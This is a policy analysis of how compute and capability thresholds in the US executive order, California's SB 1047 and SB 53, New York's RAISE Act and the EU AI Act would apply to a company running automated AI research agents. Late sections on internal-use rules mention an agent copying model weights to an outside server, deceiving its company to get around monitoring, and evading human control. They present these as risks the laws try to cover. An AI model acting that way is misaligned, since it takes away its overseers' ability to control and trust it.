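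Researchers disagree about how much agents can improve algorithms without much more compute for experiments. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, published by Epoch AI, reports that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. Gundlach and colleagues add that a method could hurt performance at small scale but help at large scale, so agents running only small experiments would discard it. Epoch AI also cites Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale.

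Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that scale matters but expects the effect to be small. He reasons that companies probably compare their newest methods with those of a few months or a year earlier, not with the LSTM, and that compute grows too little in that time to inflate the result much.

Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains one model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the second model, so efficiency seems to have improved 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of the larger run, the company uses its 2026 methods to train a model with only 10^25 operations. The 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match that one, so the gain is 2.5-fold. The example company's base model would reach the threshold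 after 11 months at the first rate and 14 months at the second, so the correction delays this by only three months.

Davidson is guessing how companies measure their progress, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the matter. Better training data may be another way around the limit. Epoch AI suggests that the need for large training runs may restrict improvements in data less than improvements in algorithms, though data improvements could also depend on scale. Agents can prepare data and write exercises for reinforcement learning in large quantities.

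### The $100 million condition

SB 1047's cost condition would have weakened the bill for a different reason. Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, about the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's H100, the standard chip of 2024. If training uses 40% of that capacity and the chip rents for $2 an hour, the cost of 10^26 operations is:

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 69.4 million chip-hours

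69.4 million × $2 ≈ $139 million

If chips cost less than about $1.44 an hour, training a model with just over 10^26 operations costs less than $100 million, and SB 1047 would no longer cover it. Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million was already below that threshold. Their price of $1.80 an hour is only slightly lower than the one used here, but their total implies that each chip performs about 7 × 10^14 useful operations per second, compared with 4 × 10^14 here.

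Newer chips lower the cost further. Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100, can perform about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers and about twice as many with 8-bit numbers. Under both the order and the bill, an operation counted the same whatever its precision. The table keeps utilisation at 40% and shows two illustrative prices, because rents vary with the supplier and contract length.

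| Chip and precision | Chip-hours for 10^26 operations | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $4 an hour | Hourly price at which the cost is $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 69.4 million | $139 million | $278 million | $1.44 |
| B200, 16-bit | 30.9 million | $62 million | $123 million | $3.24 |
| B200, 8-bit | 15.4 million | $31 million | $62 million | $6.48 |

At $4 an hour, a model trained with just over 10^26 operations on B200 chips would be covered if the developer trained it at 16 bits, but not at 8 bits. Training at 8 bits is already practical, since DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic for its V3 model that way. At $2 an hour and 8 bits, even the example company's base model would cost only $93 million and would not be covered.

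The bill's text in AGORA specifies neither a chip nor a contract length, so a developer could reasonably have argued for several different prices. The floor would also have risen with inflation from 2026, reaching about $106 million by January 2027 at 3% a year.

The gains from better methods and cheaper chips multiply. Gundlach and colleagues put hardware progress at about 32-fold over ten years, or 1.4-fold a year. If efficiency also improves threefold a year, the cost of a given capability falls about 4.2-fold a year. A model as capable as the $210 million base model would then cost $100 million after about six months, half the time it would take for the required training compute to fall to 10^26 operations.

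Zvi predicted this in 2024, when the legislature added the cost condition. He cited a rough calculation by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 operations would cost $70 million, or $110 million on older chips, and concluded that the $100 million condition had effectively replaced the 10^26 requirement.

The condition made sense because cheaper computing puts 10^26 operations within reach of smaller companies, and a cost floor keeps the bill's duties on companies that can afford them. Zvi also expected the condition to have limited effect, because the most advanced developers would soon spend far more than $100 million on a model. But the harms the bill was meant to prevent depend on what a model can do, which a floor based on spending doesn't measure.

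### Who could have changed the numbers

The Secretary of Commerce could have replaced the order's figures at any time but never did. The order was in force for just under 15 months, and during that time the department proposed a rule with the same figure of 10^26. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, it fell almost fourfold over that period.

To stay at the same level of capability, the threshold would have had to fall sharply. At the threefold rate, a threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023 would have had to drop to about 3.7 × 10^24 by October 2026, less than a fifth of the estimate for GPT-4. Many more developers would then have had to report. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and a lower threshold would cover even more.

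California's agency would have had less freedom than the Secretary. From 2027 it could have set a new operations figure each year, but the bill fixed the dollar amounts apart from inflation. At Heim and Koessler's price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so lowering the operations figure from 10^26 would have covered no additional models, and raising it far enough would have excluded some. The agency could not have covered the example company's $42 million model whatever operations figure it chose, because only the legislature could have lowered the $100 million minimum.

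Heim and Koessler think a measure called effective compute is highly promising, but say it needs more study. It multiplies a model's training compute by the gain in efficiency since a reference date. With a fivefold gain, the company's new model would count as 6 × 10^25 × 5 = 3 × 10^26 operations, which is back above the threshold.

Choosing what to measure the gain against is difficult. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that send each token through only part of the network. Their efficiency seems to improve by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. A regulator's choice of reference would therefore decide whether the company's models passed the threshold, and the regulator would need to know the company's methods to do the calculation.

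### The dropped clause on similar performance

An earlier draft of SB 1047 accounted directly for better algorithms. Zvi explains that it covered a model if training took more than 10^26 operations or if the developer could expect the model to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. The legislature removed the second condition and added the $100 million floor, so a model had to exceed both the compute threshold and the floor to be covered.

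The dropped clause would have covered the example company's new model. The base model, trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, should be well above what 10^26 operations could have produced in 2024, and the new model performs as well as the base model. Because the clause fixed its benchmark at 2024, it would also have covered models trained with less compute as methods improved. If methods improved threefold a year, about 1.1 × 10^25 operations would have been enough to reach the 2024 level by 2026. If they improved tenfold a year, 10^24 operations would have been enough, which costs less than $1 million at Heim and Koessler's price.

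Small developers would therefore have come under the bill within a few years. The draft offered a limited duty exemption to developers who could reasonably rule out that their model had, or might come close to having, a hazardous capability. Zvi thought this dealt well with harmless models, since a developer whose model was no more capable than existing safe ones could point that out. He also complained that opponents of the bill had repeatedly misrepresented the exemption.

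The clause would have been awkward to apply, because developers had no known 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations to compare theirs with. They would have had to estimate what such a model could have done by extrapolating from scaling laws, which predict loss much better than particular skills.

### Hooker's critique and the reply

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her main reason is that the relationship between compute and performance keeps changing. Better data, better optimisation and more computing at the time of use let smaller models do more. She adds that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 instead of some other number.

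Some of her evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares parameters, while the thresholds counted operations. She points out that Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. But Llama's developer trained it on far more text, about 15 trillion tokens against 3.5 trillion. By the 6 × N rule, Llama took about 7 × 10^23 operations and Falcon about 4 × 10^24. That is still a fivefold saving between models released about seven months apart, but far less than the difference in size suggests.

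Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* adds that thresholds give developers another reason to use less compute. This effect is probably small, because the example company's better method saves $168 million on a model as strong as the base model. The company would want that savings even if the method didn't also let it avoid filing some reports to the government.

The usual reply to Hooker is that leading developers use the compute they save for larger runs. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* notes that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, and predicts that new dangers will appear in them first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives some support, finding that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If the example company followed this pattern, it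 would use its better method in another run of 3 × 10^26 operations. The resulting model would once have needed 1.5 × 10^27 operations, and it would be covered.

The reply works well for a threshold meant to identify the leading companies, but recent models have made it less reliable. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set records, reportedly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A company can also use its savings to run more agents instead of training a larger model, an attractive choice when the agents do its research.

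The reply does not address developers who follow the leaders. A firm that has enough computing power for only 10^25 operations could match today's base model in about three years at the threefold rate, or 18 months at the tenfold rate. If the leading company's model was dangerous when it was trained, the second firm's equivalent would be just as dangerous unless defences had improved in the meantime.

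Hooker recommends a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, combined with other measures of risk. Such a threshold would keep pace with the leading developers without an official having to update it. However, models from less advanced developers could become more dangerous every year and still stay below the chosen percentile. The percentile would also leave out models that companies use only internally, so officials would need reports on those models before they could calculate the right threshold.

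## Would the computing-cluster trigger have caught the work?

The order's cluster trigger would have covered the machines used by the largest AI companies of 2026, whose biggest data centres have at least seven times the threshold computing capacity. The example company is a closer case, because it could do all its research on machines that fall just below or just above the threshold, depending on how officials measured a chip's speed. SB 1047 defined a cluster in much the same way but imposed no duty for owning one.

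Unlike the other triggers, the computing-cluster trigger measured machines instead of models. It therefore did not depend on what counts as training, and better algorithms would not have weakened it.

### Three definitions of a cluster

The order, the Commerce Department's proposed rule and SB 1047 all used the figure of 10^20 operations per second, but with different conditions.

| Condition | Executive Order 14110 | Proposed rule, 2024 | SB 1047 |
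|---|---|---|---|
| Place | A single data centre | None | None |
| Network speed | Over 100 gigabits a second | Over 300 gigabits a second | Over 100 gigabits a second |
| Capacity | 10^20 | More than 10^20, "without sparsity" | At least 10^20 |
| Link to training | "for training AI" | "for AI training" | "can be used for training" |
| Duty | Report the cluster | Notify, then answer questions | Check customers |

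All three required the network to connect the machines "transitively". If machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, then A and C belong to the same cluster even if no link joins them directly.

Under the order's single-site condition, a company could have divided its machines between two cities and reported neither half. The halves would have counted together under the other two texts if a fast enough network joined them, though a company could have argued that a cable between cities is not "data center networking". Epoch AI finds that companies still rarely link several campuses into one training cluster, but have done it on a smaller scale.

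Sparsity is a feature of Nvidia's chips that lets them skip some multiplications by zero. It doubles the advertised speed, but only for models whose zeros fall in a fixed pattern. The proposed rule excluded this feature, settling one of two doubts about how to measure a chip's speed.

### How many chips reach the line

The other doubt is which precision to use when measuring a cluster's speed, because chips work faster on numbers with fewer digits and none of the three texts named a precision. The speeds used for this table come from *H100*, the University of Tübingen's specification page for its own machines.

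| How officials count | Speed of one H100, per second | Chips needed for 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers, no sparsity | 9.9 × 10^14 | About 101,000 |
| 16-bit numbers, with sparsity | 1.98 × 10^15 | About 51,000 |
| 8-bit numbers, no sparsity | 1.98 × 10^15 | About 51,000 |
| 8-bit numbers, with sparsity | 3.96 × 10^15 | About 25,000 |

In the week of the signing, the trade publication Data Center Dynamics pointed out that the order did not specify a precision. It thought 16-bit was most likely because AI companies usually report their performance that way. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* put the threshold at around 50,000 H100s using 16-bit numbers. Its footnote shows that it used the chip's speed with sparsity, so without sparsity the number of chips would double.

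The order's wording suggests a lower chip count than either reading. It referred to a "theoretical maximum" and accepted "integer or floating-point operations", and a chip performs the most operations per second at its lowest precision. Newer chips can use fewer than 8 bits. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's Rubin chip can perform 3.5 × 10^16 operations a second when training with 4-bit numbers. About 2,900 of these chips, or 40 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, would reach 10^20 operations a second. The cluster threshold would therefore have covered smaller and smaller installations as chips improved, whereas better algorithms let increasingly capable models fall below the training threshold.

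The cluster figure is also connected to the training figure:

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days

A cluster exactly at the trigger's capacity limit could train a model to the 10^26 threshold in under 12 days at full theoretical speed, or in 29 days at a more realistic 40% of that speed. Companies are willing to train for months, so a cluster well below that limit can still produce a model well above the threshold.

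### A cluster that only runs agents

Under the order's text in the Federal Register, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster had to report it, whatever ran on it. The words "for training AI" describe a theoretical maximum, so they cover machines that could train models, though a company might have argued that they cover only machines that actually do. A company that used 101,000 H100s only to run research agents would have had to report them, because the same chips can train a model. SB 1047's phrase "can be used for training" is even more explicit. The only possible exception under either text was chips designed purely for inference.

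This made the cluster trigger the only one that could apply to a company solely because of the machines it used for inference. However, the order required the owner to report only the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. A report on a cluster running research agents would have looked the same as a report on one that answered customers' questions or stood idle.

The proposed rule could have produced much more information. The Federal Register lists the topics that the Bureau of Industry and Security's follow-up questions had to cover, and they all concern models and national security, not buildings or chips. A company whose base model was trained with only 5 × 10^25 operations could therefore have faced questions about its models just because it bought a large cluster. It might have replied that the rule concerned only models above the training threshold, but officials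 could also have asked about other national security concerns, which could reasonably have included research agents.

The proposal's operative clause covered "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, all of which are events. A company that had built its cluster before the rule took effect, and never expanded it, could therefore have argued that it did not have to notify the bureau. The order's word "possess" would have covered that company, and the rule's explanatory part repeats the word, so the bureau may have drafted the clause carelessly.

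### The example company's machines

Chips never reach their theoretical speed, so the company needs more capacity than its agents use. The gap is largest for inference, because a model writes one token at a time and the chip spends much of that time fetching weights from memory instead of calculating. The table assumes that agents use 10% of a chip's capacity, that training uses 40%, and that the company spreads each kind of work evenly over a year.

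| Work | Average operations a second | Share of capacity used | Capacity needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running 200,000 agents | 4 × 10^18 | 10% | 4 × 10^19 |
| 1,000 experiments | 6.3 × 10^18 | 40% | 1.6 × 10^19 |
| Five rounds of fine-tuning | 1.6 × 10^18 | 40% | 0.4 × 10^19 |
| Distilled student and its training text | 0.3 × 10^18 | 40% for training, 10% for text | 0.2 × 10^19 |
| Total | 1.2 × 10^19 | | 6.2 × 10^19 |

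The whole programme needs less than two-thirds of the computing capacity at which a cluster becomes reportable. Before the agents started work, the same machines could have trained the base model in about 140 days. The company could therefore have trained a model at three times the training threshold and used it to automate its research without ever owning a reportable cluster, although the order would still have required it to report the base model.

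That result depends on how officials counted. If the company does this work with 16-bit numbers, it needs about 63,000 H100s. At their 8-bit speed, those chips can perform about 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second, or about 2.5 × 10^20 with sparsity included, both above the threshold. Under the order's wording, the company would probably have had to report its cluster, but it could have reasonably argued for the 16-bit count.

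The total also depends on the 10% figure. It would be just over 10^20, even at 16 bits, if the agents used only 5% of the chips' capacity or if the company doubled the number of agents.

A company could have avoided reporting fairly easily. Morrison Foerster expected the order to encourage companies to build clusters just below the threshold, as export controls had led Nvidia to design chips just below a limit. Limiting cluster size would hamper a large training run, because thousands of chips must constantly exchange results. Automated research is easier to divide, because agents on different machines mostly exchange text and code, which needs little network capacity. A single experiment of 2 × 10^23 operations takes 1,000 H100s about six days. The company could therefore split its machines into several groups without fast links between them, each far below the threshold however its computing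 power was counted. It would chiefly lose the ability to combine all the machines for one large run.

### The largest sites in 2026

Epoch AI estimates the capacity of 99 AI data centres in H100-equivalents, where one unit equals the 8-bit speed of one H100 without sparsity. The five largest in late November 2026 were far above the computing-cluster threshold. The last column shows how long each would take to perform 10^26 operations at full 8-bit speed.

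| Site | Owner of the chips | Listed users | H100-equivalents | Operations a second | Time for 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,475,000 | 2.9 × 10^21 | 10 hours |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 2.0 × 10^21 | 14 hours |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 | 1.6 × 10^21 | 17 hours |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 770,000 | 1.5 × 10^21 | 18 hours |
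| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 | 1.5 × 10^21 | 18 hours |

At 16-bit precision these capacities would be about half as large, but the smallest would still be more than seven times the threshold. The example company's 63,000 chips amount to about 4% of Colossus 2, so a leading company could run the whole programme on a small part of one site.

The threshold was far more selective when the order was in force. According to Epoch AI, the leading data centres of mid-2024 had about 100,000 H100-equivalents. That is 9.9 × 10^19 operations a second at 16-bit precision, about 1% below the threshold, and about twice the threshold at 8-bit precision. Whether the world's largest AI sites were reportable would therefore have depended on which precision was used. Since August 2024, the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months.

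These figures describe data centres, which are not exactly clusters. Epoch AI treats buildings less than about 10 kilometres apart as one site, though they may not share a network. The order did not define "a single datacenter", so a campus of separate buildings might not have counted as one. These distinctions would hardly have mattered at the five largest sites, where the owner would have had to divide the chips among 15 or more unconnected buildings to bring every part below the threshold at 8-bit precision. Errors in the estimates matter even less, since Epoch AI expects its capacity figures for record-holding sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth about 80% of the time.

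Ownership is a bigger complication. Anthropic and OpenAI appear in the table only as users of other companies' chips. Amazon would have had to report New Carlisle, and Oracle would have had to report Abilene, but the order did not require them to name the tenant. A tenant with sole control of a whole site for years could arguably "possess" the cluster and have to report it too. The order did not settle this, and a company that rented only part of a site would have had a good case that it did not possess the cluster.

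### SB 1047's checks on customers

California's bill dealt with rented machines directly. Section 22604 of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), placed duties on operators of computing clusters. These duties applied whenever a customer used computing resources "that would be sufficient to train a covered model". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called them "know your customer" requirements, a term from banking.

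The operator had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. It had to repeat these checks each time the customer returned for that much computing. It also had to keep records of the checks for seven years, show them to the Attorney General on request, and be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using "to train or operate models".

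If the example company rented the machines for its agents, it would need about 40,000 H100s. The same chips could instead train a model to 10^26 operations in about 72 days. At $1.80 per chip-hour, a year's rent would be about $640 million, far above the bill's $100 million condition. The same number of operations would cost about a quarter as much in training, because training uses 40% of the chips' capacity and running agents uses only 10%. The words "would be sufficient" refer to what the resources could do, so the checks would have applied even though the company only planned to run agents.

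The bill set no period for judging whether computing resources were sufficient, so it is unclear how small a cluster could have qualified. Even 1,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about eight years. An operator would presumably have considered the length of the rental contract.

The check on the customer's intentions was the weakest part for research agents. The company could truthfully say that it did not intend to train a covered model on these machines, and the operator would then have had nothing more to assess. An earlier draft had operators ask whether the customer intended to deploy a covered model, which fits rented agents much better. The shutdown duty was stronger because it also applied to models in operation. The operator, an outside firm, could have switched off all 200,000 agents, though the bill did not specify when it should.

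Penalties were small for businesses of this size. An operator that broke section 22604 faced up to $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for a later one and $10 million in total for related violations.

None of this applied to a company that used its own machines, because it would have no customer to identify. Zvi summarised the duty as falling on those who "operate and rent out" a very large cluster. Even if Meta and Anthropic ran identical agents, the checks would have covered Anthropic's use of New Carlisle but not Meta's use of Prometheus. A company could also have avoided the checks by renting from several smaller providers, none of which had a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second.

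The order's planned reports on foreign cloud customers would have covered only those who trained large models, so a foreign firm could have rented an American cluster to run its agents without being reported.

### What capacity could reveal

For the biggest sites, capacity reports would have added little to what outsiders can already estimate. Epoch AI finds these sites through satellite images, permits and company announcements, and often works out their electrical capacity from the cooling equipment (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026). Its data covered only about 26% of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026, and smaller sites are harder to find, especially those that need less than 100 megawatts. At Colossus 2's ratio of power to computing, a cluster right at the reporting threshold needs about 43 megawatts. Mandatory reports would have been most useful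 for clusters of this size, which is also roughly the size the example company needs.

Officials could have learned more by combining a cluster's capacity with what they knew about its owner's training runs and customers. A cluster at the reporting threshold, running at 40% of capacity for a year, performs about 1.3 × 10^27 operations. Suppose its owner reported one training run of 3 × 10^26 operations that year and had no outside customers. About 10^27 operations would remain unexplained, enough to train three more base models. Officials could have concluded that the company had room for a very large research programme and asked what it was doing with the machines.

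They could not have concluded that agents were doing the research. The unexplained operations might have gone to experiments that people designed or to synthetic data for a later model, or they might never have been run. Epoch AI puts the average power consumption of these data centres at 60% to 80% of their capacity, and the order did not require owners to report consumption. A site can also run many kinds of work at once or serve several companies.

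Estimating the research computing of a company with customers requires separating their use from the company's own. Some companies now disclose this split, as Anthropic did in its filing for a stock-market listing. With that split and the company's total capacity, officials could have estimated its research computing fairly well, but they could not have determined how much went to agents rather than to experiments or final training runs.

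For a rented cluster, the owner's report to the Commerce Department would have shown the cluster's location and size, while the operator's records in California would have shown who was using it and for what stated purpose. A customer that rented 40,000 chips for a year and declared no training run would have stood out if officials had compared the two sets of records, but neither measure required them to do so.

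A cluster's capacity also stays the same when the agents running on it improve. If the example company moved its agents to a better model of the same size, it could get more research from the same 63,000 chips, and its entry in the government's records would not change.

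## What other triggers would reach automated AI research?

Several newer laws and proposals use triggers that would reach automated AI research more directly than those in the order or SB 1047. California already requires its largest AI developers to report on the risks of using their models internally, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. But both states limit that duty to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the example company could avoid it by selling little or nothing. A trigger based on research spending, or on whether a model can do AI research, would cover the company more reliably, but no American law in force uses either.

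### Counting all the training behind a model

Governor Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law defines a frontier model as a general model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It counts the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", which settles most of the doubts about models that a company trains in stages. The law has no cost condition, so a model cannot fall outside it because chip prices drop.

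The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its total training exceeds that amount. The developer then has to test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the total includes the computing used to generate synthetic training data, and a model still counts as the same model after its developer trains it further.

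| Model | Operations | Above SB 53's 10^26? | Above the EU's 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model after five rounds of fine-tuning | 3.5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Base model of 5 × 10^25 after five rounds | 10^26 | No, exactly at the line | Yes |
| Equal model built with the better method | 6 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| Student, with the text its teacher wrote | 10^25 | No | No, exactly at the line |
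| One experiment | 2 × 10^23 | No | No |

SB 53 would cover the model in the second row after a sixth round of fine-tuning. SB 1047 would have covered it only after ten, because of the $100 million condition. The student is just under the threshold in Europe. If the company must also count generated text that it filters out, discarding even 1% of the teacher's output would put the student over. California's law has no explicit rule for distilled models, according to Mondaq's comparison of it with New York's.

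Both systems are lenient towards a company that builds on someone else's model. SB 53 applies to a developer only if that developer has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing to pass the threshold. If one firm trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another adds 7 × 10^25, the result is a frontier model, but probably neither firm is a frontier developer. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another's model becomes responsible for the result only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For the example company's base model, a third is 10^26 operations, so a customer could carry out ten rounds of fine-tuning like the company's own without taking on a developer's duties.

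Better algorithms weaken these counts, as they do any compute threshold. The Commission can change the EU's figure or designate a model below 10^25 if it judges the model's capabilities or impact equivalent. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only the legislature can adopt them. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models "behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that it might then need to pass another law.

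### Testing the company instead of the model

SB 53 puts most of its duties on "large frontier developers", meaning developers of frontier models that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act now uses the same test. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the New York act doesn't cover companies that only use, host or build on models developed by others.

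The example company's agents work only for the company. Its revenue is not specified, so suppose it lives on investors' money. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, but "deploy" means giving an outsider access, which this company never does. Its only duties under the law would be to report critical safety incidents, avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and respect the protections for employees who report dangers. The duties to assess and report internal use would not apply to it.

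Spending is a better measure of this company. Its research programme needs about 63,000 H100 chips, which would cost roughly $990 million a year at $1.80 per chip-hour, before salaries. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, June 2025) for regulating the large developer as a whole, instead of particular models or uses. They suggest its spending on AI research and development as a possible trigger. Such rules can cover the small experiments, the students and the unpublished methods because they apply to the whole company.

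New York's RAISE Act briefly had a similar condition based on spending, which the company meets. In March 2026, New York replaced it with a revenue test that the company might not meet.

A law could also count all of a company's computing. Excluding the base model, the example company's agents, experiments, fine-tuning and student use about 3.9 × 10^26 operations a year. A company-wide limit of 10^26 operations would therefore apply after about 95 days.

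A company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its AI work is, though. A retailer might spend a billion dollars on AI for its warehouses, while a small firm that learned the better method could train a model as capable as the base model for $42 million. Lawmakers can exclude the retailer by counting only work on general-purpose models. They have no equally good way to cover the small firm, but without much money it can run few agents.

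### Testing whether a model can do AI research

A capability trigger applies once tests show that a model can do a certain kind of work, however much computing its training took. The leading companies have written such triggers into their safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they will take as their models improve. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) quotes examples from the 2025 versions. Anthropic had a threshold for a model able to do all the work of "an entry-level, remote-only researcher" at the company, and another for a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress. Google DeepMind had one for substantially accelerating progress beyond historical rates, and another for a model that could, at about the same cost, replace any team there working on AI capabilities. OpenAI's framework tracked a system's ability to speed up AI research, including research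 that improves the system itself.

This is the only kind of trigger that would treat the base model, the student and the model built with the better method alike if they did equally good research. The example company's agents do most of the hour-to-hour work, so their model would plausibly pass Anthropic's entry-level threshold. But doing most of a junior researcher's tasks is still some way from doing all of them, and Anthropic judged in late 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 fell short of the threshold.

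SB 53 can give these voluntary thresholds some legal force. A large frontier developer must publish a framework, explain how it decides which capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and comply with what it has published. If the framework contains a threshold for automated research, the developer breaks the law by ignoring it. But SB 53 doesn't require such a threshold, and a company can drop one as long as it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

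The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models goes further, listing "capabilities to automate AI research and development" among the sources of systemic risk that signatories must consider. A signatory's report on a model must also describe how the model has helped to develop or evaluate other models, and how the company plans to use AI in developing it over the next six months. An official would want similar information from the example company. However, the Code sets no trigger of its own. It binds only companies that have signed it, and only for models that the Act already covers.

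Measurement is the hard part. A developer cannot run the tests until it has a model, and Kwon and Casper (2026) warn in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies might train models to get the result they want. Models can also become too capable for the tests to measure, and METR's tests could barely measure Claude Mythos Preview. A regulator could instead look at the pace of a company's research, as the phrase about historical rates suggests, but METR's estimates for Anthropic varied too widely to be a sound basis for deciding whether a company had broken the law.

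### Reporting internal use

The most direct approach is to make companies report what they do with their own models, which they often have for some time before the public does. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and that METR found internal models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026.

A large frontier developer's framework under SB 53 must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its assessments of that risk. Cooley reports that New York added a similar duty when it amended the RAISE Act.

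| Provision | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as amended (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the state's office agrees to |
| Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
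| Where the model must be | Not specified in the definitions | Wholly or partly in New York |

Davis Wright Tremaine describes New York's act as applying to developers who make their models available in the state. The text from the New York State Senate is broader, covering models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". If the example company had enough revenue, the act would probably apply to it even if only one team used its agents in Manhattan. The company's disclosure statement would list owners, addresses and contacts, but not models or agents. The office can add reporting requirements by regulation, and these could cover research agents.

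Neither law treats faster AI research as a danger in itself. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In that incident, a model must help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a serious crime or cyberattack without supervision, or evade human control. An agent that escapes control could cause such an incident, but doubling the speed of research could not directly cause one.

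The definition of an incident has a similar limit. If an agent copies the base model's weights to an outside server, that counts as an incident of unauthorised exfiltration only if somebody is hurt or killed. It could also count as an incident if the agent deceived the company to get around its monitoring, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. SB 1047 would have required neither injury nor deception.

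Kwon and Casper examined American and European rules as they stood in January 2026 and found three gaps in how those rules treat internal systems. One is unclear scope, since SB 53 and the RAISE Act refer to a decision to use a model "extensively internally" without defining how much use that is. This gap is narrower than Kwon and Casper suggest, because "extensively" appears only in the provision on reviewing assessments before such a decision. The duties to manage internal risk and to send summaries cover internal use of any extent. Also, 200,000 agents working without a break are extensive use by any definition.

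Checking a changing system only at fixed times leaves another gap. Kwon and Casper describe a company that assesses a model in January, then fine-tunes it and gives it new tools every day in February. By March it may be a very different system, but the company decides for itself whether any single change was large enough to matter. The example company's agents would change in much the same way, since each round of fine-tuning draws on their latest work.

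Kwon and Casper also point out that officials know only what companies tell them. Internal models produce almost no outside evidence of the kind released models do, such as user complaints and independent studies. Officials also cannot demand documents from a company they do not know is covered. New York's register helps with that, but both states receive summaries without the underlying test results, and neither law sets up a way to check the summaries.

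Companies can fairly object that detailed reports might leak their methods to competitors, and that rules on internal use could burden ordinary experiments. Confidentiality can address the concern about leaks. Both states exempt the summaries from public-records laws, and Kwon and Casper observe that nuclear inspectors and drug regulators have long handled secrets of comparable value. The burden on research is harder to avoid, because an agent that helps build a successor is both a working tool and part of an experiment.

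An early version of New York's bill, in the State Senate's text, defined "deploy" to include a developer's own use of a frontier model. It made exceptions for developing that same model and for evaluating it or others, but not for developing a different one. The example company would therefore have had to put safeguards in place before its agents started work on a successor. Its test plan would also have had to consider running the model with more computing power and using it to create another frontier model. The law as amended contains none of these provisions.

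### Whether the EU Act covers internal models

The EU Act is unclear on whether it covers models that a company uses only internally. Pistillo first published the case for coverage in December 2025, and still called coverage an "open question" in the May 2026 revision. The argument starts from the rule that the Act applies to a company that puts an AI system into service in the Union for its own use, and a research agent is such a system.

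That alone would achieve little, because the Act does not list AI research as a high-risk use. The duties on systemic risk attach to the model, which the Act covers only once a company has placed it on the market. Pistillo relies on Recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into the developer's own system and puts that system into service. A model needs tools and permissions to do research, so nearly every model behind research agents would meet this condition.

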